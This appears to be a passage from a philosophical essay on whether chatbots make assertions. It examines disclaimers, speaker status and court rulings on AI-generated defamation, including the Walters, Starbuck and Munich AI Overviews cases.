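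The court's own reasoning was narrower. In the passages Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court considered what a user with Riehl's experience, who had seen repeated warnings, would have believed without checking. Riehl did not believe the accusation, and this counted against Walters. But his disbelief does not show that nobody asserted anything, since a witness whom the jury disbelieves has still testified. A defamation plaintiff in Delaware need not even prove that anyone believed the statement, as the state's Superior Court noted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a later ruling on similar accusations.

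### What a disclaimer changes

Some disclaimers keep what follows from counting as assertion, while others only warn readers to be careful. A novelist who puts "This is a work of fiction" at the front of a book does not assert the sentences inside it. A historian who admits in her preface that the book probably contains mistakes still asserts each sentence, and a reviewer can hold her responsible for any of them.

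A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the historian's preface. It applies equally to the answer "Madrid" and to the accusation against Walters, so it does not help a user tell them apart. If the notice cancelled the force of every output, a company could advertise a chatbot as a source of information and also maintain that it never informs anyone of anything. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes a similar complaint from Walters, who compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" Goldman, who thought Walters's case was terrible, observes that if such disclaimers prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

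ChatGPT's warning that it could not read the document was more specific and should have had more effect. If a friend admits that she never opened Guinzburg's essay and then calls it stunning, Guinzburg knows that she is not entitled to the claim and so has no entitlement to pass on. But a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as Tom was when he said that Barcelona was the capital. Riehl therefore had no right to repeat the accusation on ChatGPT's authority, but it doesn't follow that no accusation was made. Such disclaimers change what a reader may conclude from an output. Whether the output committed the chatbot or its company to anything depends on whether either could undertake a commitment.

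A disclaimer also works only if the reader sees it. Google relied on the Walters ruling when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it over false statements its AI products had made about him. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his case at that stage. The court did not know how Google's warnings were worded, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. These details also matter to philosophers, because the sound engineer can opt out of asserting only if her listeners can tell that she is testing a microphone.

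### Whose statement it was

German courts have asked more directly whether a company asserts what its AI system produces. In May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop asserting or spreading certain claims that connected two publishing companies with fraud and subscription traps, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany Google's search results. Google objected that they were not its *Behauptungen* (assertions).

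According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court called the claims in Google's overview "the defendant's own statements", because the overview used its own words and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Yet in considering freedom of speech, the court wrote that an AI's opinion is the result of an algorithm and doesn't express a conviction that anyone has acquired. It follows that Google made statements that expressed nobody's belief. That is impossible if an assertion is the outward sign of a judgement, but it makes sense if asserting something means having to answer for it.

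Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that Google had to answer for the overviews because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. Control is a good reason for liability, as it is when a factory owner has to answer for the factory's smoke, but it doesn't by itself make someone a speaker. The Munich court also needed the point that readers would take the overview as a self-contained answer. It rejected the argument that users should have checked the sources, since the overview carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable. Riehl, in the Georgia case, had received several warnings, so the two rulings are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest.

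Four days later, a court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It reasoned partly that users understand these as summaries of other people's websites and not as the operator's own communication. The legal claims differed from those in Munich, but the two courts also seem to disagree about how ordinary people read these texts, which a survey could help to settle. Vetrugno cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees German law converging on the Munich position, but the Berlin decision suggests that this is premature. Google has said that it will appeal against the Munich ruling, and the Federal Court of Justice may consider the matter in an appeal from Hamm.

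Starbuck's case in Delaware raises the question of whether a chatbot's statements about itself can be used as evidence. He alleged that Google's AI had admitted that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it was engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that he couldn't accuse the AI of routinely misrepresenting the truth and then rely on what it said. The Delaware Superior Court let both allegations stand because, at this stage of the case, it had to accept anything that was possibly true.

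The judge could have shown the same leniency to an allegation based on a machine's error log, which nobody thinks asserts anything, so her leniency does not show that she treated the chatbot as a witness. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the false statements came from "actual malice", meaning knowledge that they were false or reckless disregard for whether they were. The Delaware Superior Court held that he must prove this about the people at Google who were responsible for the statements, and did not ask whether the chatbot knew that they were false. The court also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, since Google had assumed for the sake of argument that it can.

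### Being treated as a speaker and being one

On Brandom's account, people can attribute a commitment to someone without doing so properly. Suppose the sound engineer tests the microphone by saying "The concert is cancelled", and people who have arrived early overhear her. They may all think she asserted that the concert is cancelled, but they are wrong, and they would admit it if they learned what she was doing. So a robot may not have lied even if 92% of people say it did.

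The people in the hall were missing a fact about the engineer. To test whether people who say that chatbots lie are also missing facts, researchers could explain how a language model works and whether it remembers earlier conversations, then ask again. They could also let participants answer that the chatbot only "lied" in a manner of speaking. Kneer mentions an experiment on knowledge that offered a similar choice. Most participants refused to put scare quotes around what an artificial agent "knew", which suggests that they meant the word literally. If people still said that chatbots lie after learning the relevant facts, we could no longer dismiss their answers as simple misunderstandings.

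Even well-informed listeners could be mistaken, since for Brandom an attribution isn't proper just because most people make it. But the way people treat something can sometimes give it a status it would otherwise lack. A company can make promises because the law treats it as able to make them and can force it to pay if it breaks them. Before such laws existed, someone who thought a group of merchants had made a promise as a single body, separate from its members, might have been mistaken. Legal institutions made such attributions proper by attaching consequences to them.

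Courts could in principle do the same for chatbots, but they did not in these cases. The Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separately responsible, and the Munich court attributed the overviews to Google. On a social-standing criterion, these rulings count against the claim that today's chatbots assert things. They seem to count for more than the survey results, because a tribunal's attribution affects who must pay and a survey participant's blaming a fictional robot does not.

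The law may change. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to create a legal structure giving corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm had its own money, it could be bound by what its chatbot told a customer, and a customer who was misled could claim damages from the firm instead of from the model's developer. This would still not make the chatbot a speaker in its own right, just as an airline's liability for its website doesn't make the website one.
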